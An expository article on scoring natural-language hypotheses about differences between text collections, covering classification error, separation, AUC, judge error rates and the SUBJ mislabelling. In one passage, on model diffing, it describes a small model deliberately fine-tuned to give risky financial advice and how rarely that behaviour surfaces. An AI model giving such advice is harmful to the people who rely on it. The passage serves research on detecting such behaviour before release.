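# Evaluating natural-language hypotheses without ground truth: relative error rates and human benchmarks

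## What is evaluated, and why there is no answer key

In natural-language hypothesis generation, a program, usually a large language model, writes short statements about data. It receives two sets of texts and returns a phrase that is true more often in the first set than in the second. People use such programs to compare collections too large to read, to name groups that an algorithm has found, and to explain the inner workings of neural networks. The output is hard to evaluate because nobody knows the right phrase for most real data. The usual substitute for an answer key is a sorting test. If the phrase captures a real difference, someone who has only the phrase should be able to tell which set a text came from better than by guessing. The share of texts that end up in the wrong set measures how good the phrase is.

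In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, for example, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a system built on OpenAI's GPT-3 two sets of reviews, one about Air Canada and one about its low-price subsidiary, and asked how the customers' concerns differed. One phrase it returned for the subsidiary was "mentions lack of legroom". Paid crowdworkers then read a sample of reviews from both sets. By their judgement, the phrase fitted the subsidiary's reviews more often, by about 16 percentage points.

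Such a phrase is called a *hypothesis* or *description*. It is a short statement in ordinary language that is true or false of a single sample, here one review. The subsidiary's reviews are the *target group*, and Air Canada's own reviews are the *comparison group*. The finding is only that the statement is true more often in the target group. Many of the subsidiary's passengers write about something else, and some Air Canada passengers make the same complaint.

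Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* that several different questions take the same form. For example, a unit in a neural network (often called a neuron) outputs a number for each text, and researchers want to know what kind of text makes that number high. They can put the texts that trigger the unit in the target group and other texts in the comparison group. A possible answer is "is military-related". Text clusters can be described in much the same way, since a clustering algorithm groups texts by similarity but doesn't name the groups. In the 2022 experiments, an algorithm divided 9,992 Wikipedia sentences into 64 clusters, and the system had to describe ten of them, each against all the rest.

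The groups can also differ in an outcome. The 675 problems released with the 2023 paper include comparisons of essays that received full marks with essays that received partial credit, descriptions of startups that succeeded with descriptions of those that failed, and doctors' notes on patients with and without a pneumonia diagnosis. A description that separates such groups might predict the outcome. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses newer tools for the same kind of comparison. A language model marks each document 0 or 1 for a proposed property, and the researchers compare the tallies of two datasets.

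### What the evaluator knows

In all of these uses, the evaluator knows which group each sample came from but not which description of the difference between the groups is correct. The groups come from the airline recorded by the review site, the cluster the algorithm assigned to each sentence, the unit's measured output, or the essay's grade.

A *gold label* is an answer accepted as correct, which an evaluator can use to mark outputs. Every airline review has a gold label for its group, but the question "how do these groups differ?" has none. The sorting test therefore uses the reviews' group labels to evaluate answers to that question.

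In an invented example that matches the reported gap of 16 points, 20 of 100 reviews of the subsidiary mention a lack of legroom, compared with 4 of 100 reviews of Air Canada. Someone who assigns every review that mentions a lack of legroom to the subsidiary, and the rest to Air Canada, gets 20 + 96 = 116 reviews right and 84 wrong, an error of 42%. Computing this error does not require knowing whether legroom is the "right" answer. The evaluator can compute an error for any rival description on the same 200 reviews and rank the descriptions by error.

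The 42% error should be compared with the *chance level*, the error of an uninformative description, which is 50% when both groups count equally. For example, "is about a flight" holds for every review, so it assigns all 200 to the subsidiary, and half of those assignments are wrong. A description that holds for a third of the reviews in each group also has an error of 50%. So 42% is a real but small improvement on chance, which is about what one should expect from a complaint that most passengers never make.

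### Why a reference answer is missing or unsafe

People commonly test a system that produces text by writing reference answers and scoring its outputs by their similarity to them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this infeasible for open-ended comparisons, because the purpose is to find out something unknown. An analyst who already knew the true difference between the two airlines' reviews would have little need of the system. Reading all the samples to find the answer is also impractical, because the groups in their collection average about 17,000 samples each.

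Even if someone wrote a reference answer, it would be only one of several true descriptions. In two examples from the 2023 paper, reviews with low ratings may differ from reviews with high ratings by mentioning hidden fees and poor service at the airport, and also by mentioning extra charges for carry-on bags. If the answer key listed only the first description, the second would be scored as wrong.

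In one spam dataset, the obvious description of the target group is that the messages are spam, but the 2022 system also reported that they have more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested whether this mattered by giving a classifier trained on the dataset ten of their own research messages that contained links. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed. The hyperlink description was therefore more useful for understanding what the classifier had learned, and an answer key containing only "is spam" would have missed it.

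People also disagree about what the reference should be. In a validation exercise for *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a set of annotations for auditing web text, two annotators each assigned 100 topics to categories from a list of 14. For every topic they saw fifteen keywords, ten documents and the category definitions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 15% of the topics they could not settle on a single category. The exercise was small, and some of the disagreement may come from overlapping categories. But choosing from a fixed list ought to be easier than writing a description from scratch.

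### The SUBJ dataset

The best-documented case of a wrong reference concerns SUBJ, a dataset from Pang and Lee's *A Sentimental Education* (2004). Pang and Lee wanted to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but sentences that retell the plot make this harder. Their example is a protagonist who tries to protect her "good name", where "good" carries no opinion about the film. They therefore wanted a filter to remove objective sentences first, and they needed labeled sentences to train it.

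Hand-labelled sentences were hard to find, so they labelled sentences by source. They treated 5,000 snippets of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as subjective and 5,000 sentences of plot summary from the Internet Movie Database as "(mostly) objective". This was a sensible shortcut because they needed to separate opinion from plot within film reviews. With the filter, the accuracy of one of their classifiers rose from 82.8% to 86.4%.

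Later researchers kept the labels but overlooked where they came from. Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, pooled classification datasets from 43 sources and described each label with one to three yes-or-no questions. They included SUBJ as a test of subjective against objective text, and one of their printed example questions is "Is the text objective?" They took care over the questions. Three authors wrote 441 of them, at least one other author proofread each, and the whole collection took around 200 hours. They also printed a sample sentence for each class, and the "objective" one starts with "the movie begins in the past".

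A year later the same first author used 54 tasks from that collection to test the system that describes differences between groups, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for that task. For SUBJ the system returned "is a plot summary of a film" for one class and "is a quote from a film review" for the other. The benchmark graded outputs on a four-step scale by comparing them with the human descriptions. Both film descriptions got the lowest grade, meant for outputs unrelated to the human description. The best system received that grade on only six of the 54 tasks, so SUBJ accounts for a third of its apparent failures. Zhong and colleagues (2022) then checked the 2004 paper, found the passage about the two websites, and concluded that the system's descriptions were more accurate than the human ones. They listed four papers from 2021, including one of their own, that had used SUBJ to test for subjectivity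 in general.

The old description was partly right, since most review snippets express opinions and most plot sentences do not. But the data cannot support reading it as a general claim, because SUBJ contains only writing about films. The grading is also debatable, because the scale had a level for descriptions that correlate with the reference but differ in meaning, and the film descriptions seem to belong there. The group labels were correct as a record of which website each sentence came from. If the evaluators had sorted the sentences by the film descriptions and counted the errors, their score would not have depended on anyone's idea of what the dataset was about.

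Some papers still use the old reading despite the correction. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) lists SUBJ as binary subjectivity classification, and *TATRA* (Dziuba, Kuchta and colleagues, 2026) also presents the task as deciding whether a sentence is subjective or objective. In *TATRA*, a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, got 58% of SUBJ sentences right from a plain hand-written instruction, where guessing would give about 50%. With the same kind of instruction, it got 93% on a standard test of positive against negative opinions. A task name that points at the wrong distinction would produce such a gap, but so would a small model that is bad at judging subjectivity. Other instructions and methods also brought the same model to between 64% and 82% on SUBJ, so the 58% does not prove much.

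The SUBJ reference could be corrected only because a paragraph in a 2004 paper recorded how the data was created, and no such record exists for a text cluster or a unit in a neural network.

### The judge and its two kinds of mistake

To sort reviews by "mentions lack of legroom", a person or model, called the *judge*, must decide whether the phrase applies to each review. Both papers on describing differences treat human opinion as the standard. The 2022 paper takes a majority vote of crowdworkers, and the 2023 paper averages how certain three crowdworkers are. It cost about $1,500 to have people check 21 descriptions on fewer than 200 samples each, so language models do most of the judging in practice.

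A judge can miss a real complaint or report one that isn't there. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of false cases that it rejects. In the invented sample above, 24 of the 200 reviews really mention legroom. Suppose the judge accepts 18 of those 24 and rejects 154 of the other 176. Its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity is 0.875, but it has also accepted 22 reviews that don't mention legroom, so more than half of the complaints it reports are false. Specificity therefore matters a great deal when the property is rare. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* prompts the judge to answer "NO" when unsure, which should raise specificity but lower sensitivity somewhat.

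These mistakes are separate from sorting errors, which the description can cause even when the judge is right. If a passenger of the subsidiary writes only about lost luggage, a judge correctly answers "no legroom complaint here," but the sorting still puts the review in the wrong group.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires gold labels for some of the texts, such as whether a given review mentions legroom. These are usually much easier to establish than how two airlines differ, though not for every description. Zhong and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive. The 2023 paper gives the example of "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms", and says that judging this reliably in people's own accounts of their drug use takes medical training.

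### The steps in order

1. Fix the target group and the comparison group, and hold back part of each. Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed their system one half and kept the other half for checking, so that a description could not score well merely by fitting the samples the system had seen.
2. Have each system write its description from the part it is allowed to see.
3. Let the judge decide for each held-back sample whether the description holds, without telling the judge which group the sample came from.
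4. Assign the samples for which it holds to the target group and all others to the comparison group, and count the wrong assignments. With both groups counting equally, this gives the *classification error*.
5. Rank the systems by their errors on the same groups. Because groups overlap, some error would remain even with the best possible rule (the *irreducible error*), and an error of 0.42 can be poor for one pair of groups and close to the limit for another.
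6. Ask people to describe the same groups, and score their descriptions with the same judge. Their error is the *human baseline*.
7. Score a *control*, such as a description that belongs to a different pair of groups, to find out how much a system can earn without an informative description. Then run the whole procedure on artificial data with a *planted difference*, where the right description is known because someone built it in.

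## Turning a description into an error rate

A judge reads two reviews, one drawn at random from the low-price subsidiary and one from Air Canada, and picks the one that better fits "mentions lack of legroom" without knowing which is which. Zhong and colleagues (2022) defined the quality of a description by this procedure. Its *classification accuracy* is the share of random pairs in which the judge picks the target sample, and its *classification error* is the share in which the judge picks the other. Random guessing would give 0.5 for both.

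Crowdworkers are too expensive for screening 60 candidate descriptions on hundreds of pairs each, so the researchers used a language model, UnifiedQA. They gave it both texts, labelled A and B, and asked a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A model may tend to answer "yes" whatever the texts contain, so they asked every question twice, swapping the texts the second time. A pair scores 1 if the model answers "yes" when the target sample is in position A and "no" when it is in position B, 0 for the opposite pattern, and ½ if both answers are the same. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores exactly 0.5. They used 400 random pairs per description, so the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

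### From pairs to single samples

Zhong and colleagues (2023) dropped the pairs and compared two averages. They write T(h, x) for the certainty, between 0 and 1, that description h is true of sample x. The *separation* is then

V = (average of T over the target group) − (average of T over the comparison group).

With yes/no judgements, V is the share of target samples for which the description holds, minus the share of comparison samples for which it holds. V is 1 if the description holds for every target sample and no comparison sample, 0 if it holds equally often in both groups, and negative if it holds more often in the comparison group.

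This form only works for descriptions that can be true of one text. "Is longer in sentence length" compares two texts, and "is more likely to include slang" describes a whole collection. The 2023 system had GPT-3 rewrite such phrases, changing the second to "includes slang", but it missed some faulty ones. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, that can only be true of an American Airlines review, so V could be high even if Delta's passengers complained about staff just as much. The airline's name must be removed before anyone scores the description.

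V and the classification error carry the same information if judgements are yes or no and the evaluator splits ties evenly. Let a be the share of target samples for which the description holds, and b the share of comparison samples. Draw one sample from each group. With probability a(1 − b) the description holds for the target sample only, and the judge picks correctly. With probability (1 − a)b it holds for the comparison sample only, and the judge picks wrongly. In all other cases it holds for both or for neither, and a guess is right half the time. So

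accuracy = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b) = (1 + V)/2,

error = (1 − V)/2.

In the invented sample of 200 reviews, a was 0.20 and b was 0.04. The judge gets 19.2% of pairs right and 3.2% wrong, and the remaining 77.6% are ties. Counting half the ties as right gives an accuracy of 58% and an error of 42%, the same as sorting the reviews one by one. The two methods must agree, because a sorter misplaces a share 1 − a of the target group and a share b of the comparison group, and the average of those shares is also (1 − V)/2.

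Because b can't be negative, the error can't fall below (1 − a)/2. If only 20% of one airline's passengers make a complaint, the error is at least 0.40, even if no passengers of the other airline make it.

### Real differences with errors near chance

For "mentions lack of legroom", the published V is 0.16, so the error is 0.42. The same system compared happy moments described by women with those described by men, and reported that the women's accounts more often "mentions children or family". For that description, V is 0.08 and the error is 0.46. Someone who used it to sort 100 of these accounts, with equal numbers from each group, would get about 54 right, compared with 50 for random guessing.

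Both differences were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.001 for legroom and 0.00001 for family. Family can have the smaller p-value despite being the weaker description, because a p-value measures how strong the evidence is against a difference of zero, while V is the size of the difference.

These two are typical. Across the 13 descriptions that passed human checking in the 2023 paper, V runs from 0.03 to 0.21, so the errors run from 0.485 down to 0.395. One of the two best is "discusses coronavirus-related topics", for news headlines from 2020 compared with headlines from 2019. That description is clearly accurate, but its error is still nearly 40%, mostly because many 2020 headlines were about something else.

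The crowdworkers rated on a scale from "Certainly Yes" (1) through "Neutral" (0.5) to "Certainly No" (0), rather than answering yes or no, and T is the average over three people. The 0.42 converted from V is therefore the expected error of someone who puts each review in the target group with a probability equal to the crowd's certainty, not a count of misplaced reviews. Sorting by a fixed cut-off on the same ratings could produce a higher or lower error.

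### Proposing on one half, scoring on the other

A system that proposes many descriptions and keeps the best will find one that scores well even if none describes a real difference between the groups. Suppose it proposes 60 worthless descriptions, each true of 30% of the samples in both groups, and estimates V for each from 100 samples per group. The estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.065. If they are independent, the largest of the 60 will typically be about 0.15, almost the published figure for legroom. On fresh samples, the estimate for that description will average zero.

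This is why Zhong and colleagues (2023) held back half of each group. The system works on the *exploration* half, and the evaluators score its descriptions on the *validation* half. The split matters less when there are more judgements. With 8,500 samples per group, about half of an average group in their collection, the best of the 60 worthless descriptions would reach only about 0.016.

Their results show a much larger drop. On the exploration half, a model judge gave the legroom description a V of 0.38, which is an error of 0.31. On the validation half, crowdworkers gave it a V of 0.16. The exploration figure is higher for all 13 descriptions. But the judge changed along with the data. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so most of it probably comes from the model judge's mistakes.

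A random split can also leak information between the two halves. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's answers before and after it is modified. Answers to the same prompt can be nearly identical, so if some landed in each half, the validation half would not be new data. They therefore keep all answers to one prompt in the same half.

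A random split doesn't protect against a quirk that both halves share. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. A rival system produced the hypothesis that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker, and on this dataset the phrase does predict the party. But it comes mainly from the majority party, and 95% of the speeches were from sessions with a Republican majority. Any random validation half would have the same imbalance. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. To catch this, an evaluator has to hold back whole sessions, or more generally whole sources or periods.

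### Pairs or single samples

Pairs suit comparative descriptions, and the judge doesn't have to decide how well a text must fit a description to satisfy it. For example, it is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" satisfies "mentions people", since it mentions one person, but it is easy to see that a text about a family dinner fits better. Pairs also help when the samples are already matched, as with two models' answers to the same prompt, because both texts then have the same topic.

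Single-sample judgements require fewer readings than pairwise comparisons. If a judge reads 100 samples from each group once, the formula turns those 200 judgements into the average over all 10,000 possible pairs. There is also no order effect to cancel, because the judge sees one sample at a time. The two rates a and b are easier for a reader to interpret than "wins 58% of pairs".

Those rates matter because V alone hides how often a description applies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, make this objection to ranking methods by V. Their judge reads two models' answers to a prompt and says whether the described behaviour is stronger in model A, in model B, or absent from both. They then report two numbers: the frequency f, which is the share of prompts where the judge names a model, and the accuracy acc, which is the share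 of those where it names the right one. If "absent from both" counts as a tie, the paired equivalent of V is

V = f × (2·acc − 1).

One of their test models was a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The description of this model as giving harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, so V = 0.034 and the error is 0.483. A description that applied to every prompt and pointed to the right model 51.7% of the time would have the same error. Anyone checking a model before release would want to know about the harmful advice but could ignore the other description.

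The objection holds for V as a measure of importance, but it is weaker for V as a measure of how well a description tells the two models apart, since a description that yields no prediction on 97% of prompts does that poorly. Reporting f and acc (or a and b) beside the error takes no extra work and resolves most of the problem. The 100% figure is also based on only 17 prompts, 3.4% of their 500 held-out prompts.

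### Graded scores and the area under the curve

If the judge gives each sample a score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can compute the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a random target sample scores higher than a random comparison sample, with ties counting half. This is like paired choice, except that a computer forms the pairs from single scores. AUC equals (1 + V)/2 exactly for yes/no judgements but can differ considerably from that value for graded ones, as these five descriptions from Zhong and colleagues (2023) show.

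| Description | V | Error from V | Error from AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "references pop culture…" | 0.21 | 0.395 | 0.27 |
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.395 | 0.35 |
| "Uses language that is positive or uplifting" | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "uses vivid imagery and metaphors…" | 0.09 | 0.455 | 0.35 |
| "mention disasters and crimes…" | 0.03 | 0.485 | 0.47 |

The last column is 1 − AUC, which changes the order of the descriptions. By V, the coronavirus description is clearly better than the one about positive language, but by AUC it is slightly worse. AUC depends only on which sample scores higher, while V also depends on the size of the difference. Suppose every target sample got a certainty of 0.6 and every comparison sample got 0.5. Then V would be 0.1, an error of 0.45, while AUC would be a perfect 1. Matters of degree, such as tone and imagery, tend to produce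 many small differences like this, whereas whether someone is writing about the coronavirus is closer to a yes-or-no question.

AUC is the better choice when the judge's scores are consistent but badly calibrated, for example when a model never scores a text above 60 out of 100. But AUC alone can't be used to classify a single text, because that requires a cut-off. An evaluator should choose between V and AUC before looking at the results, and should never compare an error based on one with an error based on the other.

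Pope and colleagues measure how well a description distinguishes two models using AUC. A judge reads the description and one answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 which model's described behaviour the answer matches. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On one bank of prompts, 108 of 135 descriptions passed a significance test, with an average AUC of 0.74 on new prompts about the same topic and 0.69 on prompts about other topics. After a much narrower change, an edit to a model's stored knowledge, only 41 of 135 passed, and their averages were 0.63 and 0.57. The test on other topics is stricter because a description found among prompts on one topic has to work on all the others.

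### Matching labels to clusters

When the groups are clusters, there are often dozens of them, so a label should distinguish its own cluster from the rest. A quiz can test whether it does. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) clustered 15,000 papers from each of four fields and drew 50 clusters per field. For each cluster, an annotator saw its prominent papers and journals and chose the right label from four options. The wrong labels came from random other clusters in the same field.

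When GPT-4 wrote the labels, the annotators chose correctly for 78% of clusters in plant biology, 82% in oncology, 90% in artificial intelligence and 82% in psychology. With traditional labels, which list a cluster's twelve most distinctive terms, they chose correctly for 70%, 90%, 92% and 94%, respectively. Each cluster is two percentage points, so the widest gap, in psychology, is six clusters.

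These errors of 6% to 30% are on a different scale from the 42% for legroom, because guessing among four options gives an error of 75%. The error also depends on how the wrong options are chosen. Random ones are easy to rule out, while labels from neighbouring clusters would make the quiz much harder.

The set-up also has weaknesses. The annotators were among the paper's authors, and two of them agreed on 38 of the 50 questions they both answered. The quiz also showed the same papers GPT-4 had used to write the labels. For the strings of terms, the annotators said they mostly matched keywords. In one plant biology cluster, "abscisic" appeared in both the label and two of the paper titles. A quiz with unseen papers from the same clusters would remove part of that advantage.

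*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs the quiz on individual texts. A language model assigns each text to a cluster using only the clusters' descriptions, and a cluster's score is the share of its own texts that the model assigns to it. In one clustering of solutions to school maths problems, the score was 98% for "Math problems about counting quantities of objects" and 42% for "Math word problems involving time, distance, and speed". The low score may reflect a bad description, a loose cluster, or another cluster's description that also fits. The score also ignores texts wrongly assigned from other clusters, so a broad description can score well while lowering the scores of other clusters. The classification error avoids this by counting mistakes in both groups.

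### Scoring a system that returns many descriptions

Most systems return a list of hypotheses, so ranking systems requires combining several errors into one number, and how they are combined matters. The same paper, from December 2025, uses a *sparse autoencoder* to compare datasets. This is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as thousands of units, of which only a few are active at once and most respond to one recognizable concept each. The method selects units that are active in more documents of one dataset than of the other, and a language model turns them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then marks every response for every hypothesis, and the methods are ranked by average V.

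In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other models, the sparse autoencoder's top hypothesis was that Grok-4's answers politely offer further help. Grok-4 did this 46.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next most frequent, which corresponds to an error of 0.27. A competing method, in which a language model lists differences answer by answer and an algorithm clusters them, found nearly the same thing, with a gap of 46.1 points. However, the average gap over all hypotheses that passed the check was about 33 points for the sparse autoencoder and 15 for the competing method.

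An average gives full credit to hypotheses that repeat each other. The second hypothesis on the autoencoder's list, that Grok-4 asks the user for more context, overlaps heavily with the first, yet its 45.6 points count in full. The paper therefore also reports coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis holds for the target model's answer and for no other. On coverage, the autoencoder leads when many models are compared and is level or slightly behind when there are two. The judge in these tests scored the hypotheses on the same responses that were used to generate them. When Kempf and colleagues scored an improved version of the language-model method on held-out prompts, it did about as well as the autoencoder on both frequency and accuracy.

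The other way to score a list of hypotheses is to predict with all of it at once. Sengupta and colleagues do this for a system in which one language-model agent proposes hypotheses about social data and another tests them by running statistical code. They use two procedures and report whichever works better for each method. In one, a model evaluates every hypothesis on every text, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the model's answers. In the other, a model picks the three hypotheses most relevant to a text and predicts the outcome from those hypotheses and the text.

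Predicting from a set of hypotheses gives credit for descriptions that complement each other, and it allows a lower error rate than a single rare property can achieve. With GPT-4o making the predictions, the system's hypotheses identified the party of a congressional speaker with 79% accuracy, against 73% and 74% for two earlier methods. But GPT-4o also got 74% by reading the text without any hypotheses. On a task about which counterarguments change people's minds on Reddit, the new system reached 77.5%, while the earlier methods got 61% and 59%, less than the 65% that GPT-4o got without hypotheses. The regression isolates the hypotheses' contribution better, because the text can influence the prediction only through the answers to the hypotheses. Neither procedure shows which hypotheses on the list improved the predictions, and a list can include a useless one without lowering the score.

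Held-out prediction can also test hypotheses that are not true or false of any single sample, such as a proposed mechanism. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a fixed language model is given only the hypothesis and a description of hidden comparisons between experimental conditions, without the original observations. For each comparison, it gives probabilities that the response goes up, goes down or stays the same. One score is the share of comparisons in which the most probable direction is the true one. The other is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true direction, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.6 for the true direction gives a penalty of 0.51, while a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of 3.0.

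## Choosing a judge, and when its mistakes change the ranking

Suppose a passenger writes that her knees touched the seat in front. Readers may disagree about whether this "mentions lack of legroom", so evaluators have to define the correct answer before they can count a judge's mistakes. If the correct answer is the crowdworkers' majority vote, as in Zhong and colleagues (2022), a model judge only approximates that vote and makes a mistake whenever it disagrees with the majority.

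If 60% of one population would call a sentence offensive but only 40% of another would, the majority vote that serves as the correct answer depends on where the evaluator recruits, and so does the model's measured accuracy. Descriptions that take medical or legal training to judge need specialist readers. Others can be checked without a reader. For example, a simple rule finds hyperlinks more reliably than the 2022 model judge did.

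Sometimes the people who will use the result are the most relevant judges. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) used models to score spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers. The scores correlated significantly with ratings from sighted people and from seven blind or low-vision participants.

### Cost, expertise and consistency

Crowd judgements in the 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues cost about $70 per description, so checking all 3,296 descriptions the system produced would have cost about $235,000.

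The advertised price can also be too low, because evaluators have to discard careless work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several, discarded the answers of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. That raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students who piloted the task cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

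Screening human judges helps. Zhong and colleagues (2023) admitted only crowdworkers who made at most one mistake on an eight-question test. They also warned workers against the *halo effect*, in which a reader accepts a description because something related to it is true. For example, a reader might accept that "Really love the flight!!" mentions a good breakfast because someone who enjoyed breakfast might write it, even though the text doesn't mention breakfast.

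Amazon announced that its Mechanical Turk marketplace, where the 2023 study recruited its crowdworkers, would close permanently on September 30, 2026. Anyone who repeats such a study has to recruit elsewhere and measure the new workers' error rates.

Experts know more but are scarce, and they need time to agree on the rules. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues had two experienced annotators independently label 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews in five batches. The annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines after each batch, yet they revised 48 sentences in a second round. Two of the students who labelled other sentences for the study misread the guidelines. When a sentence praised the food and didn't mention the price, they marked the price as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. If asked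 whether sentences comment on the price, they would have wrongly said yes to many. A majority vote corrects such a misreading only if most voters don't share it.

Language models are cheap enough that an evaluator can have the same model judge every sample with the same instructions, but its answers can still vary between runs. Donhauser and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 3 27B five times and kept the labels that appeared in most runs. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes in every run, such as always missing the same kind of complaint.

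Recent models compare well with careful people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares them using one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three authors, all doctoral students, coded the texts independently, as did 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with them much less. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that divided the students, and clearer coding rules raised agreement among the students and between students and models. GPT-5.5 helped write the coding rules, which might have favoured the models, but the main findings also held for three studies with their original, more detailed rules.

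This is good evidence for using a current model in place of a crowd. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because a judge can agree closely with people on average and still make more mistakes on some descriptions, or in some groups, than in others.

An older comparison shows that a poor judge can still get the order right. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had several kinds of raters score 400 descriptions from 0 to 2 for relevance to the user's goal. GPT-3 had written half of them with the goal in its instructions and half without. Every kind of rater gave the half written with the goal a higher average score. The gap was 0.48 in the researchers' own ratings, 0.37 in GPT-4's and only 0.12 in the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers got the order right even though their ratings of individual descriptions had a rank correlation of just 0.10 with the researchers'.

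### How mistakes shrink a difference

For yes/no judgements of single samples, the effect of judge error follows from a short calculation. Let *a* and *b* again be the shares of the target and comparison groups for which the description is true. In the target group, the judge accepts the true cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it accepts false cases at a rate of 1 − specificity. The share it accepts is therefore

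observed *a* = sensitivity × *a* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *a*)

= (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *a* + (1 − specificity).

The same equation holds for the comparison group, with *b* in place of *a*. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the last term cancels when one subtracts the two shares, which leaves

observed V = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true V.

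Statisticians call the factor in brackets *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge who ignores the text, and negative for one who is wrong more often than a random guesser.

In the invented legroom sample, the judge's sensitivity was 0.75 and its specificity 0.875, so J is 0.625. The true V of 0.16 shrinks to 0.10, and the classification error rises from 0.42 to 0.45. If J is 0.625 for every description, every V shrinks by the same proportion, and the ranking stays the same as long as the samples are large enough. But smaller differences are harder to detect, so the evaluator needs roughly 1/J² times as many samples for the same statistical certainty, or about 2.5 times as many here.

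### When unequal mistakes reverse a ranking

The ranking can change when some descriptions are harder to judge than others. For example, it may be harder to judge whether a text has a certain tone or kind of imagery than whether it mentions a particular thing.

| | Description A | Description B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True share, target group | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True share, comparison group | 0.20 | 0.10 |
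| True V | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity / specificity | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Observed V | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Observed error | 0.425 | 0.41 |

A is the better description, with a true error of 0.35 against 0.40, but the evaluator ranks B higher. This happens whenever the ratio of B's J to A's J is larger than the ratio of A's true V to B's. Here the first ratio is 1.8 and the second is 1.5. Collecting more samples only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong order. A ranking of systems can go wrong in the same way, because a system that writes about keywords and named things has an advantage over one that writes about style or attitude.

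If the judge's error rates differ between the groups, they can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose a description holds for 30% of the samples in both groups. The judge never accepts a false case, but its sensitivity is 0.9 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, perhaps because people in the second group express the same complaint in slang. It accepts 27% of the first group and 21% of the second, so observed V is 0.06 while true V is zero. Two of the 13 published discoveries from the 2023 study have a V of 0.06 or less.

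Human judges can make this mistake too, even if nobody tells them which group a text came from. Zhong and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility about their finding that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. If crowdworkers associate women's activities with family, they may see family in a woman's account that doesn't mention it. Suppose 30% of the accounts in each group mention family, and crowdworkers catch every one. A specificity of 0.99 for the men's accounts and 0.88 for the women's would then produce the published V of 0.08. There is no evidence that the crowdworkers were this biased, but the published scores can't rule it out.

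Changing the judge partway through a comparison also makes the error rates unequal. When Venugopalan and colleagues compared nine models, a newer version of their judge scored some models on two of the measures. They marked the affected results and analysed how much the choice of judge mattered. Evaluators should do at least this much if one judge can't score everything.

### What happened when people checked the model

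In 2022, Zhong and colleagues tested their model judge by giving it the human-written description for each of their 54 tasks and asking it to separate the two classes. Its accuracy was well below 1. Larger judges did better, but the researchers concluded that automatic evaluation might not yet be feasible. The test underestimated the judge's accuracy because some of the human-written descriptions were inaccurate, such as the one for SUBJ.

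The 2023 study allows a more direct comparison, because it gives V by model and by crowdworkers for the same 13 descriptions. The judge was Flan-T5, a Google model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 3,138 crowd-rated pairs of a description and a text. To keep the test fair, they never used a judge trained on ratings from the problem at hand. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.71. These are five of the 13:

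| Description | V by crowdworkers | V by model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| "involves physical activity…" | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| "uses vivid imagery and metaphors…" | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| "contains keywords related to business…" | 0.08 | 0.35 |

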